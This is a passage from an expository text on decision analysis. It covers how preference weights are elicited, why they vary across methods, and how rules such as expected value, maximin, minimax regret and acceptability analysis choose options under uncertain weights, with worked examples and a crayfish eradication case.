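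Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also worked out where the reversals come from. They took a cash amount between a person's prices for the two bets and asked the person to choose between the cash and each bet. Someone who prices a bet above the cash but chooses the cash has overpriced the bet. Overpricing of the riskier bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals, and only 10% were genuine cycles. But "overpriced" here only means priced too high compared with the person's choices, so the bias could be in the choices rather than the prices.

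It is also unclear whether the markets helped participants find their true preferences or the penalties just taught them to make their answers agree. One way to find out would be to start two groups with different methods and see whether practice leads both to the same weights. Consistent answers alone wouldn't settle the question, because people can be consistent even when something arbitrary has influenced their choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) discusses this as "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary number influences people's choices, but they choose consistently as long as that number stays the same.

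Even if Plott is right about markets, few people get that kind of practice with the weights that matter most to them. A patient, for example, doesn't choose a cancer treatment repeatedly and get feedback after each choice.

### Weights that the question creates

Slovic argues that people construct a preference when asked about a complex or unfamiliar decision. They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, rely on the most important objective, or ignore small differences. The earlier *Measuring Labile Values* argues that the elicitation procedure may strongly influence the values of people who haven't formed clear ones. The procedure can introduce random error, systematic error or overly extreme judgments.

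In his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", Baruch Fischhoff took the less sweeping position that people may hold a few basic values firmly and have to work out everything more specific. A patient can be certain that she wants to live longer and to avoid exhaustion without having worked out how much exhaustion she would accept for a longer life.

In one experiment that Slovic reports, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but said the computer was worth more money. In another, he had people adjust pairs of options until both were equally good. When they later chose within each pair, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important objective, although they should have picked more or less at random.

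These results fit Plott's view as well as Slovic's, because people would reverse their preferences in the same predictable ways if they had fixed weights that each method distorted differently. The two views differ on what happens after careful thought and practice. Plott expects a person to reach the same weights from different starting points, while on Slovic's view the weights can depend on how the person got there. Comparing two first answers therefore can't show which view is right, however large the gap between them.

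The difference affects what an analyst should do. Slovic and two colleagues wrote that survey designers should work as architects of values, "not as archaeologists". They recommended structured methods based on several objectives, to help people build answers they can defend. Some answers are still better than others. A house buyer may have no exact price in mind for an extra bedroom but be sure it is worth more than £100 and less than £200,000. If a method produces a weight that implies a price outside that range, the weight is wrong.

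### Preferences with gaps

Standard utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called this "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. He thought it inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of a patient who must choose between 20 more years at 70% quality of life and 15 more years at 90%, and who may be unable to say which is better.

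Such a gap in her preferences is different from a tie. If the treatments were exactly equal, an extra week of life from the first would make it better, but if she can't compare them, the extra week may not settle the choice. Experimenters need carefully designed questions to detect the difference. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants could select several items from a menu. Those who selected everything got a random item, so indifferent people lost nothing by saying so. Those who selected only some items lost money if they later switched to one they had left out.

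Karni and Vierø describe another experiment, in which people chose between a bet and a series of lotteries with the same prizes but different chances of winning. They could also take a 50-50 mixture of the two. About half the participants took the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. Indifference doesn't explain this well, because a person should be indifferent between the bet and a lottery at only one chance of winning. But the experiment was about uncertain odds, so it is only indirect evidence about weights.

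Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, apply the idea to decisions with several objectives. They count something as a preference only if it lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in presentation. Their evidence includes a choice between cleaning a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and partially for $250,000. Among people who chose directly, 48% favored the complete program, compared with only 12% of those who adjusted a number until the programs were equally good. Cailloux and Destercke would treat random slips as noise around a complete preference, but not systematic reversals like this one.

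Their conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Someone who follows Plott can reply that people do have a preference about the beach and that one of the two methods measures it incorrectly.

Whatever causes incomplete preferences, there are well-developed ways to represent them mathematically. Aumann showed that a single utility function can give every preferred option a higher utility, but an option with higher utility isn't necessarily preferred. (His 1964 correction notes that one of his theorems needs stronger assumptions unless a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences.) Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. A person prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. If the scores are fixed and the value model is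 additive, the functions differ only in their weights, so the set of functions becomes a weight set.

A weight set can't represent cycles in people's choices, because if x beats y and y beats z under every weight vector, then x also beats z. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices under uncertainty with both gaps and cycles, and notes that researchers have yet to test a standard model that allows both.

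### Keeping the rankings that hold under every framing

Bernheim and Rangel compare options without deciding whose theory of preference is correct. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may influence a choice but shouldn't count in judging its outcome. Examples are the order of a list, a default or an arbitrary number the person has just seen. They count option x as unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

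This relation never forms a cycle, even when the person's choices do. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. Because they picked a when they could have had c, c is not unambiguously better than a, which breaks the cycle.

The elicitation method can count as an ancillary condition too. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the choices under each condition maximize some utility function, and every set of options can occur under every condition, their rule ranks one option above another exactly when all of those functions do. For the four methods in the example, the rule ranks B above C and leaves A and B unranked. Applying the theory to these methods stretches it somewhat, because the theory takes choices as input and a rating of importance isn't a choice.

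If every method must agree on a ranking, a single bad questionnaire can block one that all the others support. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude some conditions, for example those that confuse or manipulate people. These exclusions can decide the outcome. If the weights of 0.50 and 0.55 came from abstract questions about importance, an analyst might reasonably drop them because such questions neglect ranges. Only 0.62 and 0.75 would be left, and A would beat B. An analyst who preferred B could instead look for faults in the other two methods. Analysts should therefore justify an exclusion with evidence about the method, ideally before anyone sees which option it favors.

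### A probability distribution for noise and bias

If a true weight exists, it makes sense to ask how likely each possible value is. A simple model of the answers is

answer by method m = true weight + bias of m + error

The error changes each time the person answers, but the bias stays the same, so repeating a method and averaging the answers reduces only the error.

Comparing methods shows how much their biases differ, but not how large each bias is. If we ignore error, the gap between 0.75 and 0.50 means that one method's bias is 0.25 higher than the other's. The true weight could be 0.50, with biases of 0, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.25, or it could be 0.70, with biases of −0.20, −0.15, −0.08 and 0.05. Both explanations reproduce all four answers. We can add any amount to every bias and subtract it from the true weight without changing the answers. A bias that all the methods share therefore can't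 be detected from the answers alone, however many people take part and however often they answer.

Detecting bias in a weighting method takes outside evidence. Rezaei had students estimate quantities with known values, and could see that SMART and swing weighting erred in the same direction. For preferences, an analyst might compare the weights with decisions the person has made after long experience, or assume that one method is unbiased. Either standard can be disputed, as the managers' weights for the nuclear waste site were.

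Once analysts have made assumptions about bias, they can use each answer to update a probability distribution over the weights. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, do this with choices between pairs of options. In their model, a person chooses according to the true difference in value between the two options plus a normally distributed error.

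If we assume the four weights in the example are equally likely, the probability that A is better than B is 50%. The person then chooses A over B, and the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Weight | A's value minus B's | Chance of choosing A | Probability after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.050 | 31% | 14% |
| 0.55 | −0.015 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.62 | 0.034 | 63% | 28% |
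| 0.75 | 0.125 | 89% | 39% |

Dividing each chance by the sum of all four gives the last column. The probability that A is better rises to 67%. The low weights remain possible because someone with a weight of 0.50 would still choose A 31% of the time.

### A weight set for indeterminacy

If the person has no precise weight, those probabilities don't describe anything. A weight set makes the weaker claim that her answers leave these weight vectors open. x then beats y only if it has the higher value for every weight vector in the set, in which case analysts say that x dominates y. Cailloux and Destercke describe a similar idea, "necessary preference", which holds when every model compatible with a person's statements gives the same preference.

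In the example, we can let the set include every weight from 0.50 to 0.75 on the first objective. B dominates C, so we can eliminate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so choosing between them requires another rule, such as limiting the largest possible regret.

The set contains infinitely many weights, but checking dominance takes only two calculations. The difference in value between two options is

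v(x) − v(y) = w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are now the scores. This expression is linear in the weights. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, and each point in a convex set with finitely many corners is a weighted average of those corners. The difference at that point is the same average of the differences at the corners. If they are all positive, so is their average.

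B leads C by 0.05 at a weight of 0.50 and by 0.225 at 0.75. A weight of 0.60 is 60% of the way from the upper corner, 0.75, to the lower one, 0.50, so B's lead there is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.12. The weights of 0.55 and 0.62 also lie between the corners, so they can't change the result.

The shortcut works for comparing two options, but not for listing every option that could be best. If the weights ran from 0.30 to 0.75, C would be best at the lower corner and A at the upper one. B would be best at neither corner, but it is best for all weights between 0.429 and 0.571.

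Weight sets have their own weakness, because they treat every answer as correct. If the person chooses A over B by mistake, a strict weight set excludes every weight below 0.571, possibly including those that fit her best. A few contradictory answers can leave the set empty. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, criticize earlier methods based on sets of feasible weights for this reason. An analyst who suspects both indeterminacy and noise can ask for ranges instead of exact answers, as a study of an invasive crayfish did.

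### An invasive crayfish in Sweden

In November 2012 people found marmorkrebs, a crayfish that reproduces by cloning, in Swedish waters. The authorities had to decide whether to try to eradicate any that might remain after the winter. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) revisited the decision in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*. They considered six options and four objectives: harm to other species, how long the harm lasts, feasibility and cost. Each option had a score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) on every objective.

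Edsman, who supplied the expert judgments, went through the weighting procedure twice. The first session used slightly different levels but led to the same overall conclusions. Sahlin and colleagues report the second session, and the weight set comes from the ranges Edsman gave in it, not from the difference between the two sessions.

The procedure was a form of swing weighting with lotteries. Edsman preferred a certain loss of one point on harm to other species to a 60% chance of losing two points on feasibility. When the chance was only 35%, he preferred to take it. One point of harm to other species was therefore worth between 0.7 and 1.2 points of feasibility, and the weights had to stand in the same ratio. Similar questions put the weight on duration at 0.8 to 1.0 times the weight on feasibility, and the weight on cost at 0.04 to 0.10 times. Two ends for each of three ratios give a convex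 set with eight corners:

| Objective | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to other species | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Duration of harm | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Cost | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Sahlin and colleagues combined these corners with wide ranges for the chance that crayfish were still present and that each measure would work. Two drastic options, using a biocide and raising the water's pH, were worse than the alternatives throughout. A finer analysis also eliminated draining and dredging. Three options remained: removing crayfish by fishing, draining the water to remove them by hand, and doing nothing, which is what the authorities had done.

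The case against the biocide doesn't depend on the exact weights, or even on whether any crayfish were left. If they are certain to survive, doing nothing scores 1 on harm and duration but still scores 4 on feasibility and cost. Its value, recalculated from the published scores, is then at least about 2.0 at every corner, while the value of the biocide, which is certain to work, is never more than about 1.7. The result does depend on the scores, and an analyst who treated eradication as an objective in its own right might have reached a different conclusion with the same expert.

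Sahlin and colleagues also used a cautious test, which rejects an option only if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of another. They needed it because the options change the chance that crayfish survive. When only the weights are uncertain, this test keeps too many options. Suppose the earlier example had an option D with scores of 0.85 and 0.15. D is worse than A on both objectives, but its highest value, 0.675, is above A's lowest, 0.55, so the test would keep D. Comparing D with A under each possible set of weights eliminates it.

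### Why a range across methods is not a confidence interval

The range from 0.50 to 0.75 resembles a confidence interval but has no stated probability of containing the true weight. Suppose a true weight exists, the four answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The range then misses the true weight only if all four answers err on the same side, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. Even in this ideal case, the range contains the true weight 87.5% of the time, below the 95% typical of confidence intervals. If the methods share a bias, this probability can be far lower.

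Confidence intervals usually narrow as data accumulate, but a range across methods can only stay the same or widen as an analyst adds methods. Leaving one out can narrow it. The ends of the range come from the most extreme methods, which may be the least reliable. If the 0.75 came from the AHP's usual scale, the balanced scale might have given 0.60 for the same verbal answers, and the range would have ended at 0.62 instead of 0.75.

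The safest use of the range is to test whether the disagreement matters to the decision. C loses to B at any weight above 0.429, so the disagreement doesn't matter for C, but it does matter for the choice between A and B, because their ranking reverses at 0.571, well inside the range.

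## Which option should be chosen when the weights are uncertain?

Option A is better than B only if the weight on the first objective is above 0.571. Only two of the four methods give a weight that high, so together they don't settle the choice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls choosing among undominated options the hard part of deciding under uncertainty. Decision theorists agree that nobody should pick a dominated option, but they disagree about which of several rules to use for choosing among the rest. In Manski's view, someone who follows one of these rules can call the choice reasonable but not optimal.

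Decision analysts have long eliminated dominated options and then used a rule to choose among the rest. *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 1992) extended SMART so that people could give a range for an objective's relative importance instead of an exact number. Their later method, presented in *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (2001), turns imprecise answers into a set of possible models and uses dominance and decision rules to reach a recommendation. Their review *Preference Programming* finds the same combination in a family of methods.

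### Averaging over the weights

If the four weights are equally likely, the obvious rule is to choose the option with the highest average value, called the expected value. A's four values average 0.6235, and B is worth 0.60 under every weight, so this rule selects A.

Value is linear in the weights, which allows a shortcut. If E stands for the average over the possible weight vectors, the average value of an option with scores x₁ to xₙ is

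E[v(x)] = E[w₁]x₁ + E[w₂]x₂ + … + E[wₙ]xₙ

The analyst can therefore average the weights first and evaluate each option once. The mean weight on the first objective is 0.605, and 0.605 × 0.9 + 0.395 × 0.2 = 0.6235, as before.

The rule therefore does not depend on how far apart the methods' weights are. Suppose two methods gave weights of 0.21 and 1.00 for another person. The mean is again 0.605, so the rule again selects A. But if 0.21 is right, A is worth 0.35 and C is worth 0.75. Choosing A then loses 0.40, much more than any loss possible under the four original weights.

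A defender of averaging can accept this. If the probabilities are sound, the rule gives the most value on average over many such decisions. It also gives the smallest average regret, because the best attainable value under each weight doesn't depend on which option she picks. A's average regret is 0.016, compared with 0.040 for B.

The probabilities are harder to defend, because treating the methods as equally likely to be right makes the result depend on which methods the analyst happened to use. Two more questionnaires that each gave a weight of 0.50 would lower the mean to 0.57, and B would narrowly win. The decision would reverse even if those questionnaires shared a flaw with one of the original methods and so added very little information. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the methods share.

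### The average depends on the scale

Multiplying all the weights in a vector by the same positive number doesn't change the resulting ranking of the options. Analysts can therefore scale a single vector so that its weights sum to 1, as they usually do, or so that the weight on one objective is 1. But when they average several vectors, the choice of scaling can change the ranking, as the two extreme answers show.

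| Scale | Weight of 0.50 | Weight of 0.75 | Average | First objective's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Second objective fixed at 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.667 |
| First objective fixed at 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.33 | 1, 0.67 | 0.600 |

Fixing the second objective's weight at 1 doubles the first vector and quadruples the second, so the second vector has twice as much influence on the average. This has the same effect as keeping weights that sum to 1 and changing the probabilities from 50–50 to 33–67. Fixing the first objective's weight at 1 instead is like changing the probabilities to 60–40.

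All three averages are above 0.571, so A still beats B. But if B scored 0.64 on both objectives instead of 0.60, A would need an average above 0.629 to win. A would then win on the scale with the second objective fixed at 1, and B would win on the other two, even though the answers and their probabilities were the same.

Boutilier (2003) raised this problem for software that acts on behalf of a user whose utility function it doesn't know exactly. Averaging over the possible functions gives decisions that depend on how each function is represented, so he examined when such an average makes sense.

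Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose someone gives two theories equal probability. Under the first, an act is 10 units better than its alternative, and under the second, it is 3 units worse. Averaging these numbers requires a way to convert one theory's units into the other's, and neither theory includes one.

One possible solution is to stretch each scale so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Applied to the weights of 0.50 and 0.75, this reverses the choice:

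| Option | Weight 0.50, stretched | Weight 0.75, stretched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.50, the three options differ by at most 0.05. Stretching makes that difference count as much as the difference of 0.35 at a weight of 0.75. This is hard to justify for a single person, who may be nearly indifferent between the options if her weight is 0.50.

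There is still a reason to look only at the available options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a decision maker who is unsure of its own utility function and must choose between a known outcome and a lottery over many outcomes. Under each utility function, only the value of the known outcome and the expected value of the lottery matter for this choice. A scale built from the available options uses only such values, but it changes whenever an option is added or removed.

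The problem is easier for one person's weights than for moral theories, because the analyst can look for something whose value isn't in doubt. Someone may know what $1,000 is worth to her and be unsure only how much she would pay for a shorter commute. It then makes sense to fix the weight on money at 1 and average the amounts she might pay. Making the weights sum to 1 assumes instead that improving every objective from worst to best is worth the same in total, whichever set of weights is right. This may be a fair approximation, but analysts should adopt it deliberately, since it can determine the result.

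### Choosing the best worst case

A more cautious person may prefer not to use probabilities. They can instead use the worst-case rule, or maximin, and choose the option whose lowest value across the weight set is highest. For weights between 0.50 and 0.75, the lowest values are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.375 for C, so they would choose B.

B is attractive because it is worth 0.60 whichever weight is right. But the rule evaluates each option at only one weight. If she chooses B instead of A, she gains at most 0.05 and could lose as much as 0.125.

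The rule also favors options whose scores are close together, since their value hardly depends on the weights. If the set contained every weight from 0 to 1, an option's worst case would be its lowest score, and the person's answers would not affect the choice.

A less obvious weakness is that the result depends on where zero is set on the scoring scale. Suppose the analyst sets zero at the middle of the first objective's range instead of the bottom, which lowers each score on that objective by 0.5. The differences between the options stay the same, but A's worst case is now 0.30 and B's is 0.225, so the rule picks A. The change lowers every value by 0.25 at a weight of 0.50 but by 0.375 at a weight of 0.75, so B's worst case now occurs at a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.50 and falls below A's.

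In the crayfish case, Sahlin and colleagues found that fishing had a better worst case than the other two remaining options. They concluded that fishing would have been a better choice than doing nothing.

That conclusion holds without the worst-case rule. In the published scores, fishing is as easy and cheap as doing nothing, and it has a 5% to 25% chance of removing any crayfish that remain. So if there is any chance that crayfish are present, fishing is better than doing nothing under every weight vector in the set. The rule matters only for the choice between fishing and draining, because draining has a higher chance of success but scores lower on feasibility and cost.

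### Minimizing the largest regret

The value of an option under an unfavorable weight vector may be low because every option has a low value there. Regret corrects for this by comparing the option with the best one available under the same weights:

regret of x under w = (highest value of any option under w) − (value of x under w)

Minimax regret finds each option's largest regret across the weight set and picks the option for which it is smallest.

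| Option | Regret at 0.50 | Regret at 0.75 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A wins because it is never more than 0.05 below the best option. As with dominance, checking the two ends of the range is enough, because an option's shortfall against each other option is largest at one of them. Moving the starting point of a scale doesn't affect the choice either, because it changes the values of the best option and the chosen option by the same amount.

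The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret rule for people who are unsure about the state of the world. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues applied it to uncertainty about what a person wants in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006). They define regret as the most a user could lose because the recommending system doesn't know the user's utility function exactly. Wang and Boutilier used the same measure to choose which questions to ask users in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

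Boutilier and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring regret to an average. It is difficult to assign believable probabilities to the utility functions of a wide range of users, but upper and lower bounds are usually easier to obtain. The largest regret is also an upper limit on the expected loss, whatever the probabilities turn out to be. They report that this guarantee matters to procurement clients, who dislike the risk of missing out on savings even when the odds are low.

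They also acknowledge objections to the rule. Savage could not defend it categorically. A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would say that people should judge for themselves how likely each possibility is. Someone who thinks a weight of 0.75 is very unlikely has no good reason to let it determine B's regret. They respond to the complaint that the rule is too cautious by saying that a few well-chosen questions can often make the largest regret very small. That helps only when the user is available and can answer.

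Regret is also useful when the decision maker can split a choice between options. Manski considers a planner who assigns patients to two treatments without knowing which is better. The worst-case rule gives every patient the same treatment, while minimax regret divides the patients between the two, which limits the loss whichever treatment turns out to be worse.

Suppose a planner can divide patients between health programs A and B in any proportion. If a share q goes to A, the regret is 0.05q at a weight of 0.50 and 0.125(1 − q) at a weight of 0.75. The largest regret is lowest when these are equal, which happens when q is about 0.71. It is then 0.036, compared with 0.05 if everyone is in A. The planner would still put everyone in B under the worst-case rule, and everyone in A when averaging over the four weights.

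### Counting the weights that favor each option

All these rules start from weights that somebody has supplied. In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) instead looked for the weights that would make each option the best. Their method, stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, is designed for several decision makers who need not state any preferences. It gives three results for each option. The acceptability index measures the share of possible weights that make the option the best, and the central weight vector is a typical set of those weights. The confidence factor shows whether the scores are accurate enough to support an informed decision.

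In the example, we can treat all weights on the first objective from 0.50 to 0.75 as equally likely. A is best above 0.571, so its acceptability is (0.75 − 0.571) / 0.25, or 71%. B's acceptability is 29% and C's is zero. The central weights are 0.66 for A and 0.54 for B.

A committee whose members can't agree on weights can still use these numbers to see what each member would have to believe to support B. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) develops the method further for group decisions.

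However, the index is a seriously flawed rule for choosing because it measures how often an option is best but not by how much. Suppose nobody has given any answers, so the weight can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A and C are each best for 43% of the weights, and B for only 14%. Yet B has the highest average value, the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret. B also comes second for the other 86% of the weights, which an analyst can find by counting second places as well as first places.

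Treating all weights as equally likely is also an assumption that affects the result. A range of 0.50 to 0.75 means that the first objective has between one and three times the weight of the second. A's acceptability is 71% if all weights in that range are equally likely, 83% if all ratios from one to three are equally likely, and 63% if all inverse ratios from one third to one are equally likely. If we use only the four original answers, A is best for half of them.

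### When an option that nobody chooses changes the choice

Suppose a new option, D, becomes available with scores of 0.4 and 1.0. Its value is 0.70 at a weight of 0.50 and 0.55 at a weight of 0.75. The table shows what each rule recommends before and after D is added.

| Rule | A, B and C available | D added |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average over the four weights | A (0.624) | D (0.637) |
| Best worst case | B (0.60) | B (0.60) |
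| Smallest maximum regret | A (0.05) | B (0.125) |
| Best for most weights from 0.50 to 0.75 | A (71%) | A (54%) |

After D is added, choosing by average selects D, which is unsurprising because D has the highest average. The minimax regret choice changes from A to B, even though both were already available and D is not chosen. This is because A, at a weight of 0.50, is now 0.15 below the best option instead of 0.05, while B's largest regret is still 0.125. D's largest regret is 0.175.

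Boutilier and colleagues list this among the rule's known difficulties, as a violation of the principle of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who controls the list of options could add one to steer the choice. A partial defense is that regret measures how far a choice might fall short of what was possible, and adding D changes what was possible. That explains why the limit on the loss changes, but not why A should become worse than B when neither has changed.

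Once D is available, B is not the best option under any weight, since D is best below 0.615 and A is best above it. A planner who can put half the patients in A and half in D gets average scores of 0.65 and 0.60, better than B on one objective and equal on the other, and so has no reason to choose B. Tossing a coin between A and D gives the same averages, but someone who minimizes regret can still object that the coin will deliver only one of the two, and that either could turn out to be at least 0.15 below the best option.

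An added option affects regret only if it is better than all the existing ones under some weight in the set, so clearly inferior options can't distort the result. Because other options might, a sensible precaution is to agree on the list of realistic options before calculating anything, and to check whether removing one of them would change the choice.

### Two health-care problems with weights from language models

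*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) compares average weights with the worst-case rule in planning health services. The weights came from language models prompted to take roles such as patient or clinic scheduler. The paper doesn't claim that these weights match the preferences of real patients or staff, so it is mainly useful for seeing how the two rules behave.

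Models in three roles used a scale of 1 to 9 to rate the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime at an outpatient clinic. The researchers varied the conditions at the clinic and how the ratings were revised after the first round, which produced 16 sets of weights. They cut off the highest and lowest 5% of the weights on each objective and allowed every combination within those limits. The two rules chose different schedules in 10 of the 16 cases.

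In one case, the prompts described a clinic with a lot of overtime, and overtime got the largest average weight, 0.42. The average weights led to a schedule with 50 minutes of waiting in total, 15 minutes of idle time and 6 minutes of overtime. The worst-case rule led to one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. It allowed more overtime because the longer waits would score very badly if the weight on waiting were near the top of its range. Compared with the first schedule, the second was about 3% worse at the average weights and about 4% better in the worst case.

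The models chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department that differed in average waiting time and in how many hours a week a minor injuries unit was open. Boresta and colleagues used the choices to infer a range of weights for each of two models in each of three roles. The rules led to different plans in five of the six cases. When the larger model took the role of a patient, the average weight led to 74 opening hours a week and the worst-case rule led to 56. The average wait was only about a minute longer with 56 hours.

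These counts show that the choice of rule often matters, but some of the disagreements are trivial. With the larger model in the operations role, two plans swap ranks at a weight of 0.658, close to the average weight of 0.662. At the average weight, the lower-ranked of the two was only 0.2% worse.

A bigger problem is the quality of the ranges, because the models tended to pick whichever plan came first. The larger model did so in 69% to 82% of the comparisons set aside for testing. Only two of the six cases showed clear evidence that the plans' outcomes helped to predict the choices once the order was taken into account. When the smaller model answered as a patient or as a physician, the range covered every weight from 0 to 1. The worst-case rule then used nothing from the model's answers, and it selected a plan that no single weight would have made best. No decision rule can recover preferences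 that the answers don't contain, though stronger models may be less sensitive to order than these small ones.

The variation in the outpatient ranges came partly from repeated answers and different clinic descriptions, and partly from roles that were meant to have different priorities. Averaging treats a scheduler's and a provider's priorities as noisy measurements of the same thing, while the worst-case rule treats them as possibilities to guard against. Neither is obviously the right way to settle a conflict between two people who want different things.

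### Matching the rule to the disagreement

If the four weights are noisy readings of one true weight, averaging suits the problem best. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, and the analyst can give more probability to methods that have proved more accurate. Averaging also suits cases where the analyst can estimate a method's bias, for example from evidence that it neglects ranges, and correct the weight first. The analyst still needs a reason for using a particular scale, and it is worth checking whether another plausible scale would change which option is chosen.

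When the analyst suspects bias but can't say how large it is, the probabilities are mostly guesswork. Minimax regret is then easier to defend because it needs only the limits of the range. In the example, it supports A, which is at most 0.05 worse than the best option for any weight between 0.50 and 0.75. The person can understand and check that claim. The limits should be checked carefully, since the method that gives the most extreme weight can determine the result.

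If she has no precise weight, the average has no true value to estimate, and regret doesn't measure a shortfall from what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts goods that can't be compared precisely among the four major challenges to expected utility theory. On this view, A and B are both permissible, and she may choose between them for reasons outside the model. Regret can still help if she expects to settle on a weight later, because A will be close to the best choice whichever weight in the range she comes to accept.

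The worst-case rule is most appealing when falling below some level would be a disaster. Even then, a limit on the objective itself, such as a minimum survival rate, is safer than a limit on the weighted value, which depends on where the analyst starts each scale. The rule can also make sense when each weight vector belongs to a different person and the aim is to protect whoever does worst, if their values are comparable. Acceptability analysis is more useful earlier in such a group decision, when people want to know which priorities would lead to which option.

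The person in the example only needs to know whether her weight is above or below 0.571. Her choice of rule matters only because the range includes that number, and a reliable answer would settle the choice between A and B under all four rules.

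## When is it worth asking again or postponing the choice?

Finding out whether the person's weight on the first objective is above 0.571 takes effort, and A is already a reasonable option for her. How much effort is justified depends on how much the answer could improve her choice.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose she is choosing between jobs. Her first objective is yearly salary, with a range of $20,000, and her second is a short commute, with a range of two hours a day. Job A pays $6,000 more than job B but takes 48 minutes longer to reach. If the four weights are equally likely, she takes A unless she learns more.

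| Weight on salary | Best job | Gain over A | Gain in yearly salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | B | 0.050 | $2,000 |
| 0.55 | B | 0.015 | $545 |
| 0.62 | A | 0 | $0 |
| 0.75 | A | 0 | $0 |
| Average | | 0.016 | $636 |

The average gain is the value of information, the expected value of choosing after learning the weight minus the expected value of choosing now:

value of information = E[highest v(x)] − highest E[v(x)] = 0.640 − 0.624 = 0.016

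This equals A's average regret. A question isn't worth asking if answering it takes time and effort worth more than 0.016 to her, even if it would reveal her weight exactly. That limit is about $640 a year, or $3,200 over five years in the job, so she can justify a good deal of thought. (The dollar figures hold the value of salary fixed and treat only the value of commuting time as uncertain.) If she doesn't trust the probabilities, she can use A's largest regret, 0.05, as an upper limit.

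Real answers are worth less than perfect information because they contain errors. Suppose she chooses between descriptions of A and B, and the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, as before. If she picks A, the decision stays the same. If she picks B, which happens 43% of the time, B is then better than A by 0.010 on average. Asking the question is therefore worth 0.43 × 0.010, or about 0.004, a quarter of the value of perfect information.

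A question is worth asking only if its answer could change her choice. Asking her to compare B with C can't help, because B is better under all four weights. Once she knows that her weight is either 0.62 or 0.75, finding out which can't help either, since A is best in both cases. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* adds that even relevant information can be ignored if the burden of getting it outweighs the improvement in the decision.

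However, several questions can be worth asking even when no single one would be. If the standard deviation of the error were 0.5, she would keep A after either answer to a single question, but four answers in a row in favor of B would change her mind.

### Letting each answer determine the next question

With a fixed questionnaire, everyone answers the same questions, including many that can't affect their choice. Adaptive questioning uses the answers so far to choose the next question. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) developed a Bayesian version for pregnant women deciding whether to test for chromosomal abnormalities. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman values the possible outcomes.

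The procedure starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy under the current distribution.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. If it is below a chosen threshold, recommend that strategy.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and return to the first step.

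Each question offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst outcome. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, for a given outcome, the most valuable question sets the gamble's odds at a point where two strategies are equally good. Similarly, in the job example, asking whether the weight is above 0.571 is worth the full 0.016, compared with 0.0125 for asking whether it is above 0.525 and 0.008 for 0.70.

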